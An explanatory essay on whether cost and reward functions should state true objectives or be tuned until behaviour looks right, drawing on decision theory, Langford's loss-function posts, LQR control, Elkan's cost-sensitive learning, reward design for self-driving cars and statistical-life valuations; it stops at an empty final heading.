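# Specifying versus tuning the loss function: should costs state what matters or be adjusted until the behaviour looks right?

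## What do cost functions do, and how does specifying one differ from tuning it?

A cost function assigns a number to each outcome or decision, with lower numbers better. Statisticians and machine learning researchers usually call it a loss function. Economists, and people who train systems by trial and error, tend to work with rewards or utilities, where higher is better. A reward is a negative cost, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. Spam filters, route planners and walking robots all depend on such functions, and somebody has to choose the numbers in them.

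Designers choose cost functions in two ways. Specifying means choosing costs because the designer can defend them as a statement of the true objective, which is what the designer or the affected people want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. Tuning means changing costs because the change makes the system behave as the designer wishes. Most working systems contain both kinds of cost, and it is rarely possible to tell from the final numbers which costs were specified and which were tuned.

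### From costs to actions

A system that acts in the world seldom knows exactly what will follow. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, deals with this by attaching probabilities to the possibilities. Write $s$ for a state of the world that the system cannot be sure of, $P(s)$ for its probability, and $C(a,s)$ for the cost of the outcome when the system takes action $a$ and the state turns out to be $s$. The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability. The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

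$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s P(s)\,C(a,s)$$

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. If each decision stands alone, the best policy applies the formula to each one separately, with probabilities that reflect what the system has seen so far. If an action affects later situations, the best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost over the whole sequence of decisions.

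Multiplying every cost by ten, or adding five to every cost, does not change the choice of action. A cost of 999 therefore has meaning only relative to the other costs in the same problem.

The formula also takes the costs as given. In *Decision Theory Under Scrutiny*, the roboticist Steven LaValle (2020) opens his list of doubts about the theory by asking how anyone determines the costs and why we should believe that minimising their expected value is right. He warns that mistakes about the limits of decision theory carry over into the planning systems engineers build on it.

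### A robot that may brake

Suppose a delivery robot sees something ahead that may be a pedestrian, and it can brake or drive on. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents a collision and that driving on always causes one if a pedestrian is there. The designer has given needless braking a cost of 1 and a collision a cost of 999.

| | Pedestrian there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 |
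| Drive on | 999 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is there. Braking has an expected cost of $1-p$, since it costs something only when nobody is there. Driving on has an expected cost of $999p$. The robot should brake when $999p > 1-p$, which gives the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+999} = 0.001$$

The robot brakes when $p$ is above one in a thousand. At $p = 0.005$, for example, braking has an expected cost of 0.995 and driving on has an expected cost of 4.995. At $p = 0.0005$, braking has an expected cost of 0.9995 and driving on has an expected cost of 0.4995, so the robot keeps going.

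Over a thousand occasions at exactly the threshold, a robot that always drives on will have one collision, at a cost of 999. One that always brakes will stop needlessly 999 times, for the same total cost. Choosing 999 as the cost of a collision therefore means judging one collision to be as bad as 999 needless stops. People can argue about that judgment without ever having watched the robot move.

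Suppose the designer changes 999 to 99. The threshold rises tenfold, to $1/(1+99) = 0.01$, and the robot no longer brakes when the chance is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. She might have arrived at this edit in at least two ways.

In one, she had set the original figure assuming a heavy, fast vehicle. She then learns that the company will build a light robot with a padded front that moves at walking pace, so a typical collision would cause a bruise. Collisions matter less than she had assumed, and 99 is her revised estimate of how much less. This change is a specification because she would have made it even if the robot had never left the workshop.

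In the other, the robot has been out for a week, and customers complain that it keeps stopping for shadows and litter bins. She keeps lowering the collision cost and watching the results, and settles on 99 because the complaints stop there. She has tuned the cost without learning anything about how bad it is to hit someone.

The edit and the robot's behaviour the next day are the same in both cases, but her reason for the edit differs, and what would justify changing the number back depends on that reason. In the first case it would be new information about injuries, and in the second, new information about braking. A better camera might provide the latter, because a robot that brakes at shadows may have good costs but a poor estimate of $p$.

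The distinction between specifying and tuning is sometimes blurred. A designer who watches the robot halt on a steep ramp may realise that she had never considered what a sudden stop does to the parcels. She is reacting to behaviour, but she has learned something about the true objective.

### Langford's two meanings of "loss"

Machine learning researchers have a similar disagreement. In early 2005 John Langford, who writes the machine learning blog hunch.net, observed that his colleagues used the word "loss" in two different senses. In the first, the problem determines the loss. If the task is to sort emails into two classes and every mistake is equally bad, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise (called 0-1 loss). If some mistakes are worse than others, as for the braking robot, the loss gives the worse ones more weight. Langford identified this sense with decision theory and preferred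 it.

Others choose a loss function because an algorithm can minimise it efficiently, whether or not anyone ever incurs that loss in practice. Examples include hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, and log loss, common in Bayesian work. Langford conceded that such functions often make the optimisation tractable, but he compared the practice to searching for lost keys where the light is good. In a review from the same year, *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, he complained that a paper by Yann LeCun and Fu Jie Huang used "loss" in this second sense, which he found unnatural.

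Langford's main example was log loss, which is $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 if the predictor gave the event even odds, about 20 if it gave it a chance in a million, and infinite if it ruled it out. Langford described a contest that one entrant would have won except for a single, very confident mistake. He thought few real losses behave like that.

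Readers pushed back, and some made good points. One pointed out that when data is sent down a wire, log loss measures something real, the length of the code word. Under Langford's later post *Question*, which asks when a designer should bring the loss function into the process, another reader added that log loss gives the growth rate of capital for a gambler who reinvests the winnings. An infinite loss then means only that the gambler has lost everything. For these people, the problem does determine log loss. Using log loss is therefore neither specification nor tuning until somebody says why they chose it, and the same is true of the change from 999 to 99.

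The other defence was that the loss people care about is often too hard to minimise directly. The standard example is 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. A small change to one of a classifier's weights usually doesn't change how any email is classified, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Squared loss, the square of the gap between the prediction and the right answer, changes slightly with each small change to a weight. One commenter on *Question* called minimising 0-1 loss usually hopeless, and defended log loss, squared loss and hinge loss as stand-ins for it. Another rejected this, arguing that people should specify the loss before training and should not train on one loss and evaluate on another.

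Langford had never claimed that any particular loss was always wrong, and he partly agreed with the defenders. In *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification* he called the computational advantages of a proxy (a cost function that a system optimises in place of the true objective) substantial, and asked which proxy is best. He compared proxies by how badly a predictor could do on 0-1 loss, which measures its error rate, while doing well on the proxy. If a predictor's squared loss exceeds the best achievable by only 0.0001, its error rate can still exceed the best achievable by up to 0.02, because the bound on the excess error rate is twice the square root of the excess squared loss. With hinge loss the two excesses shrink in proportion, so Langford preferred it. He distrusted log loss because it has no upper limit, which can make the optimisation unstable. Throughout, he judged proxies by how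 well optimising them reduces the loss that the world imposes.

A loss chosen for convenience is not necessarily tuned. A researcher who minimises hinge loss because it is tractable can check the result against a written standard by counting mistakes, whereas a designer who adjusts costs until the robot "drives nicely" can judge it only by eye. The researcher's substitution becomes a problem when it goes unmentioned. *predictive models* (2006), a post on the language-processing blog NLPers, complains that papers say the task is to minimise misclassification when it rarely is. The blogger would prefer researchers to name the loss they care about, admit that they don't know how to minimise it, and say what they minimised instead. The blogger sees the same fault, in a form that is harder to detect, when researchers collect data, label it, solve the labelling problem, and only then define the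 original problem to fit the solution.

A convenient loss can also have a meaning that its user did not intend. Langford's *Loss Function Semantics* (2007) lists the meanings of some common losses. Minimising squared error means predicting the mean, and minimising absolute error means predicting the median. If five waits for a bus last 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 minutes, a forecaster trained on squared error will correctly predict 10 minutes, and one trained on absolute error will correctly predict 3. Langford suggested starting with the meaning one wants and choosing a loss to match. The first commenter objected that this was backwards, because in decision theory the loss comes first and determines the prediction. Langford agreed that people often start with the loss, but said that newcomers can find theirs difficult to state and that a short list of losses with known meanings helps them. That seems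 right, and it makes the list an aid to specifying.

### Where the costs go in

The braking robot estimated $p$ without using the costs, then used them to set the threshold. In *Question*, Langford describes this as the standard Bayesian recipe. The alternative is to train the system from the start to minimise the designer's own loss. Langford finds it unclear which approach is better, but leans towards the second because, in his experience, the most direct optimisation usually performs best.

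In a commenter's example, predicting "yes" when the truth is "no" costs one dollar, and predicting "no" when the truth is "yes" costs two. Under the Bayesian recipe, the classifier should predict "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds $1/(1+2)$, or one third. Langford replied that a designer can build the same costs into training by making the "yes" examples count double. For the robot, each pedestrian in the training data would count 999 times.

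The commenter also saw a practical advantage in keeping the costs separate, which is that they can change without any retraining. The designer who moves from 999 to 99 shifts one threshold and leaves the pedestrian detector alone. If she had trained the costs in, she would have to train again, and others would find it harder to tell which parts of the robot's behaviour came from its costs and which from its beliefs about pedestrians. Another commenter was more sceptical of the approach because Bayesian methods are optimal only under strong assumptions about the model, and models are often badly wrong.

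### The engineer's knobs

Control engineers have lived with adjustable costs for decades and mostly do so without embarrassment. One of their standard tools is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, a method for steering a system at the lowest total cost when linear equations describe its motion well enough. The cost has two parts:

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^T Q x + u^T R u\right) dt$$

Here $x$ measures how far the system is from where it should be, and $u$ is the control effort, such as the force of a motor. $Q$ holds the weights on the errors, and $R$ holds the weights on the effort. In the simplest case, the expression inside the brackets is a weighted sum of squares.

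The *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR) Notebook*, which is teaching software, applies this to a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. The first controller puts a weight of 100,000 on the pendulum's angle, 1,000 on its angular velocity and 1 on the motor force, and ignores where the cart ends up. If those weights state what matters, a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) is as bad as pushing with a force of about 32 units. The notebook contains no argument for that, and a student following it would be unlikely to look for one. The weights are kept because the resulting controller holds the pendulum upright.

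The exercise then varies the weights in two sets of twelve simulations. The first set raises $R$ from 0 to 5.5. The controller's pushes become gentler, and at the larger values they are too weak and the pendulum falls over. The second set fixes $R$ at 5 and raises $Q$ from zero. The pendulum also falls when $Q$ is zero, and it settles faster as $Q$ grows. According to the notebook, too large a $Q$ can require more force than the motor can deliver. All of this is tuning, and it is a good way to learn what the weights do.

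The same weights can also be read as a statement of what matters. *What Is LQR Optimal Control?*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the company that makes the engineering software MATLAB, introduces them through a choice of transport. A chief executive might take a helicopter and a student might ride a bicycle, and each choice is optimal given how much the traveller cares about speed and expense. On this account, an engineer picks $Q$ and $R$ by deciding how much performance matters compared with energy.

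Bryson's rule, a common rule of thumb, sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of the quantity it penalises. If the pendulum may lean by at most 0.1 radians and the motor may push with at most 10 units of force, the weights are 100 and 0.01, and either quantity at its limit adds 1 to the cost. An engineer who chose 0.1 radians because the pendulum would hit a shelf beyond that point has specified the weight on the angle. If the engineer then doubles that weight because the plot looks shaky, the new weight implies a limit of about 0.07 radians, even though the pendulum can still lean 0.1 radians before hitting the shelf.

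## Why get the costs right first?

An engineer who doubles a weight because a plot looks shaky may still end up with a good controller. The case for specifying is mainly about what happens when nobody is looking at the plot. A delivery robot will meet far more streets and pedestrians than its designer can watch, so most of its behaviour will never have had her approval. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

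1. Costs can represent what matters.
2. The designer can estimate what is likely (the system's beliefs) separately from what is bad (its costs).
3. The system comes close to minimising expected cost.
4. Therefore it will act well even in situations that nobody tested.

If the costs rank gambles as the designer would and the probabilities are sound, the action with the lowest expected cost is the one she would choose given the same information. This holds even in situations nobody has seen before. Each of these assumptions can be false, though, and the damage differs from case to case.

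### What a cost function can represent

It isn't obvious that one number can capture how bad an outcome is, or that averaging such numbers is the right way to compare risks. The usual defence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who asked in the 1940s what someone's preferences between gambles must be like for expected utility (expected cost with the sign reversed) to reproduce them. They found four conditions, known as axioms:

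- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both come mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

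*Axioms of rationality* (LaValle, 2020) sums up the last axiom as "There is no heaven or hell": no outcome is so good or so bad that it decides the choice however unlikely it is. People act this way even when one of the outcomes is death, though the idea can sound wrong. Those who say they wouldn't risk their lives for ten dollars will still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

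Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from their scale and starting point. The robot's collision cost means that the designer is indifferent between a guaranteed needless stop and a 1-in-999 chance of a collision.

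Independence attracts the most famous objection, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which wins at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
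| Gamble D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Offered A or B, many people take B, the certain $2,400. Offered C or D, many of them take C, because they will probably win nothing either way and C has the bigger prize. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D. Independence requires people to ignore what two options have in common, and without the last column A is identical to C and B to D. Writing $u$ for utility, choosing B over A implies

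$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing C over D implies the opposite. No utilities can produce both choices.

Some theorists reply that these people are making a mistake. Others say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than getting nothing after a long shot, so the table should list them as different outcomes. This reply keeps the axiom but weakens it, because if any awkward preference can count as a new outcome, the axiom rules out very little. The objection seems fairly weak for a fleet of robots that decides whether to brake a million times a year, because no option has a certain outcome and the total cost will be close to the average cost multiplied by the number of decisions. It has more force for a single decision that could end in catastrophe.

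A more practical difficulty is that companies and regulators often state safety as a limit. Suppose the instruction is to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected collisions below a fixed ceiling. Plans A and B both sit exactly at the ceiling, but A makes 100 deliveries a day and B makes 80. Plan C exceeds the ceiling. The instruction ranks A above B and B above C. Any gamble between A and C with even a tiny chance of C exceeds the ceiling, so it is worse than B. If there is no chance of C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so the instruction violates Continuity, and no collision cost, however large, can reproduce it exactly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and shows that such limits can also violate Independence.

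Completeness also rules out some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward function assumes that any two of the values involved can be compared. A designer with no view on how a bruised pedestrian compares with a late delivery of medicine still has to enter a number.

Robots usually add up costs one step at a time, and to justify this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Roughly, the amount by which one future is better than another must not depend on what came before, except through a discount factor. A designer might think a second hard stop is worse than the first because the parcels have already shifted. Her preference violates the axiom if the robot keeps no record of the parcels, but she can often fix this by adding the parcels' condition to the robot's description of its situation.

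If the costs misrepresent what matters, even a robot with an accurate detector and a good planner will reliably make the wrong trade-off. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the numbers. In *Constructing a utility function* (2020), LaValle warns that most people write cost functions without considering the axioms, and advises against too much confidence in the resulting decisions.

### Thresholds that follow from costs

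The classic case for keeping beliefs apart from costs comes from the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He considers systems that sort examples into two classes when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If correct answers cost nothing, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

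where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. With costs of 1 and 999 this is the braking robot's threshold of 0.001. Nobody has to look for the threshold by experiment, because it follows from the costs.

The advantage is clearer when the costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card purchase of $x$ dollars. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a genuine purchase earns 2% of $x$, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of $x$. Refusal is the better choice when the probability of fraud is above

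$$p^*(x) = \frac{20+0.02x}{40+1.02x}$$

The threshold is 15.5% for a $100 purchase and 2.1% for a $10,000 purchase. The bank should therefore refuse some large purchases that are very probably genuine. The same four costs give a threshold for every amount, including amounts no customer has ever spent, whereas someone adjusting thresholds by eye would have to start again for each size of purchase.

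Elkan also shows how easily a cost table can go wrong. A well-known set of German loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But a refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. A consistent table gives every refusal a cost of 0, a repaid loan −1 and a default 5. With either table, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six, so the mistake would affect its accounts but not its lending decisions. Four repaid loans leave the bank 8 units better off than one repaid loan, one default and one refusal of each kind, but the difference is only 6 under the faulty table.

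Langford suggests building costs into training by making some examples count more, and Elkan proves how much to reweight them. Elkan then argues that reweighting barely changes what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and then computing the decision from the estimated probabilities.

That advice works best when the model is roughly right. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares estimating the model first with choosing it by how well its decisions turn out. It measures regret, which is how much worse a decision does than the best possible one. If the family of models includes the truth and there is plenty of data, estimating first gives lower regret across the whole distribution, not just on average. If the family excludes the truth, choosing the model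 by its decisions does better. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, confirm the pattern with finite data and find that estimating first can keep its advantage when the model is only slightly wrong.

These results limit the second premise, but they don't support tuning the costs. The integrated method adjusts the model to suit the costs and doesn't change the costs themselves. If anything, it makes correct costs more important, because a mistake in them carries over into the model.

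### A detector that exaggerates

Suppose the braking robot has its original costs, but its detector reports ten times the true probability of a pedestrian. The robot brakes when the detector reports 0.001, although the true probability is only 0.0001. This would explain the complaints about shadows and litter bins.

When the designer cuts the collision cost to 99, the braking threshold moves to a reported collision probability of 0.01, which is a true probability of 0.001. The robot now brakes exactly when it should, but only because the error in the cost cancels the error in the reported probability, so watching it brake would reveal neither error.

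A year later, another engineer corrects the detector's exaggerated probabilities so that they match the true ones. This makes the robot more dangerous, because the threshold is still 0.01. The robot now drives on at true risks of up to 1%, ten times the intended limit. In a thousand encounters at a true risk of 0.5%, it will hit about five people and avoid 995 needless stops. By the original judgment, five collisions are as bad as 4,995 needless stops.

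A tuned collision cost can cause trouble even before anyone changes the detector. Suppose the robot also uses that cost to choose routes, with risks taken from accident records. A shortcut saves time worth half a needless stop and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. At a cost of 999, the expected collision cost is 0.999, more than the 0.5 saved, so the robot takes the long way round. At 99, it is only 0.099, so the robot takes the shortcut. The lower figure compensated for a fault in the detector that does not affect the accident records.

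She could have calibrated the detector by dividing its output by ten. A pedestrian would then be there about 1% of the time when it reports 1%. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that without calibration, a designer can't rely on the threshold that the costs imply.

Adjusting the threshold by experiment is also reasonable, as long as the costs stay fixed. Elkan recommends finding a threshold empirically for classifiers that give far too extreme probabilities but still rank examples in roughly the right order. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes one way to do this, by trying each candidate threshold on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. If the designer had kept the cost at 999 and had enough data, she would have settled on a reported threshold of about 0.01, and the robot would have braked just as it did after her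 edit. But her files would have recorded the change as a correction to the detector, so whoever repaired the detector would know to remove it, and the correction would never have affected the route planner.

### Systems that do not minimise their costs

The braking robot compares two numbers and picks the smaller, so it almost certainly minimises expected cost. Experiments are needed to find out whether a system that has learned its behaviour does the same. Language models are convenient to test because a researcher can state the costs in the prompt.

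Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 0.1, a model should answer whenever its confidence is at least 9%. At a penalty of 100, it should answer only if its confidence is at least 99%. The models, most of them from 2025, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

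The researchers then computed whether to answer from each model's stated confidence and the penalty, instead of letting the model decide. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it had not used in its own choices. The new score was still worse than the zero it would have earned by never answering. The models were far too confident, so part of the fault lay in their beliefs.

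*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different experiment. Given the option to abstain, the model Gemma 3 27B did so mostly when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a confidence threshold in the instructions, it abstained more often as the threshold rose. Models may be failing to convert a penalty into a threshold, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

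Greater ability doesn't reliably solve the problem. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigned costs to wrong answers on 15,000 questions, half of which a model ought to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the older GPT-5 (75% against 61%), but refused fewer of the questions it should have refused (62% against 80%). Its overall score, which takes the costs into account, was slightly lower. This is a looser test of the premise, because the models never saw the costs, but it suggests that designers can't count on a capable model to work out for itself which mistakes matter most.

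When a system falls well short of minimising its costs, correct costs no longer guarantee good behaviour. A designer can compute the decision outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. In some cases, deliberately using a different cost function works better.

### Situations nobody tested

Suppose all three premises hold, and the company moves the robot from a business park, where a pedestrian is ahead 1% of the time, to a high street, where one is ahead 10% of the time. In the business park, a blurry shape had a 0.05% chance of being a pedestrian, so the robot drove on. Elkan derives a formula for updating such a probability when the base rate changes, assuming that pedestrians and litter bins each look the same in both places. On the high street, the formula gives the same shape a chance of about 0.55%, so the robot brakes. The company didn't have to observe the robot there first or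 change the collision cost.

The costs must still cover the situations the robot meets in the new place. The designer's table contains only stops and collisions, so a robot that brakes in front of an ambulance incurs at most the cost of one needless stop. The first premise was already false for that situation, but the designer could not have discovered this in the business park.

Two standard textbooks give advice that fits this argument. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig recommend designing performance measures "according to what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than how the designer thinks the system should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about how to do the task in the system's starting policy or initial value estimates.

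Getting the costs right comes first because a method that is good in one situation can be bad in another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses a reward function that penalises a car for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually sensible, but the penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A cost on collisions would favour moving away.

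*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out in a footnote that Sutton and Barto don't always follow their own rule. The Dyna-Q+ agent in their textbook learns by building a model of its surroundings and practising on it. Because the model can go out of date, they replace the reward $r$ with $r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that situation and $\kappa$ is a small constant. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, an action untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.1. The bonus rewards the agent for retrying neglected actions, which nobody wants for its own sake. In Sutton and Barto's defence, it applies only while the agent practises on its model, and the reward in the world is still $r$. An agent that could work out how likely its surroundings were to have changed, and what it would gain by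 checking, would not need the bonus.

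## How can a cost function be justified?

A designer can ask herself directly which outcomes she prefers, for example whether she would rather the parcel arrived late or broken. Her answer doesn't depend on which algorithm will later minimise the costs, and with enough answers she can work out what the numbers should be. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor watching the robot will give her those numbers.

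### Listing what matters

Any outcome that the designer leaves out has a cost of zero. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues suggest counting progress towards the destination, time, collisions, broken laws, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Counting something twice is also a mistake. If the list contains both collisions and repair bills, damage to the car from a collision is counted twice.

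Some items are hard to measure even when everyone agrees that they belong in the cost function. An obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues prefer the one that cancels. How bad it is to end up halfway also depends on whether the passenger was going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

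A cost function should be based on outcomes, not methods, as the textbooks advise. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a grid as quickly as possible. If every step costs 1, the total cost is the number of steps, which is what the designer wants to keep low. If she instead gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, the robot can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

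Mistakes of this sort are common in published work. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 13 of them, the rewards clearly included shaping, meaning rewards added to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome. Cars were rewarded for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. One team acknowledged that its racing car missed the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the rewards for guidance from the rewards for good outcomes, so a reader could not tell what was supposed to matter.

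### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

It is much easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to say by how much. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the rewards against a judgement that hardly anyone would dispute, that it is better for a car to stay parked than to drive well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. In Knox's example, a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing finishes with 3, while the parked car has 0. The designer probably thought of the −1 as a punishment and never added up the score for the whole drive.

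Getting the order right isn't enough, because a car always runs some risk of crashing. Write $G$ for the total reward of a drive, and take three drives, with A worse than B and B worse than C. The Continuity axiom guarantees a gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. If that gamble gives C with probability $p$, then

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

This $p$ is called the indifference point. Knox's slides give a crash (A) a reward of −50, staying parked (B) 0 and arriving (C) 10. The equation becomes $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, so $p = 50/60$, or about 0.83. With these rewards, driving is worthwhile as long as the car arrives more than five times for every crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it should set off, although few people would be willing to ride in it. The rewards put the three outcomes in the right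 order, so comparing pairs of outcomes would not have revealed this problem.

The equation can also be solved for $G(A)$. A designer who would accept at most one crash in a million trips sets $p$ to 0.999999 and gets about −10 million. She can do this before choosing a learning algorithm.

To compare the published rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues turned each indifference point into a distance. At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the usual distance. The distance per crash is therefore

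$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

For the rewards of −50, 0 and 10, this is 5.5 trip lengths, or 55 km if each trip is 10 km long.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive between crashes from police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers in their fifties travel the longest distance and 16- and 17-year-olds the shortest. For a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they assumed a crash risk 37 times as high, based on a published estimate for drivers with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving over staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

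The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, and the calculation leaves out the discounting of future rewards that nearly all the papers used. These problems seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. The trained cars may have driven better than this, since a car can crash less often than its reward function allows. The researchers worked in simulators, and all eight teams that described their design process had arrived at their rewards by trial and error.

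Some designers might reply that a severe crash penalty would stop the car from learning at all. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to stay parked, and it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. The largest penalty that still allows learning depends on how well the car drives at the time, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too small once it improves. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can decide on the true penalty, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true one as the driving improves. This is a sensible answer, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

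The software can also shrink a large penalty, because some learning algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1. A crash penalty of −1,000,000 then becomes −1, the same size as a reward of +1 for arriving.

### A price for a life

A cost function can only add up delay, fuel and bruises if they share a common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, with each outcome valued at what people would pay to get it or avoid it. Governments have openly done this for decades, even for deaths.

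The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value describes what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of a million people would pay $14.20 to cut their chance of dying by one in a million, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

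People already make such trade-offs. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety affects which jobs they take and which products they buy. The Department of Health and Human Services has its own estimates, which its *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025) bases on a review of research into willingness to pay.

The designer of the delivery robot could use the transport figure to check her collision cost of 999 needless stops. If a needless stop wastes ten cents' worth of time and one collision in 100,000 kills somebody, the risk of death makes a collision cost $142, or 1,420 needless stops, before she counts injuries. Anyone who disagrees can say which of the three inputs is wrong.

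The official value is also open to dispute. When the department first set one in 1993, it was $2.5 million, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Consumer prices have only a little more than doubled since then, so most of the increase is not inflation. Part of it reflects rising incomes, because people with more money will pay more for safety. This link to income causes problems when analysts apply values across countries. Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze (2025) point out in *The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety* that many poorer countries have no estimate of their own, so analysts adapt figures from elsewhere to local conditions. If they scale the figure to local incomes, a guard rail that saves the same number of lives looks like a worse investment in a poor country than in a rich one.

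Others object to using such figures at all, or stop using them. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported in January that the US Environmental Protection Agency would no longer put a monetary value on health benefits when setting air pollution limits and would count only the costs to industry. Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, said she was worried about what this could mean for health, and other experts feared more sickness and deaths. Health remains part of the trade-off even without a price, because a benefit with no figure counts as zero when officials add up the money on each side.

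### Whose preferences count?

The delivery company pays for late parcels, while pedestrians suffer the collisions, so the two are unlikely to have the same indifference point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers one person's preferences and provides no way to combine several people's. Voting doesn't always solve this, because three people can each have transitive preferences and still produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, which no cost function can represent.

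Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large among those with a stake in how a car drives. The weight each group deserves may differ by region, and even between uses of the same car. They propose adding up everyone's expected gains and losses in money. This is more defensible than counting only the company's profit, but if analysts measure the gains by willingness to pay, richer people's preferences will count more. Knox and colleagues also looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the people it affects, and found none. A designer who uses people's answers to justify her costs should at least say whom she asked.

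### From answers to weights

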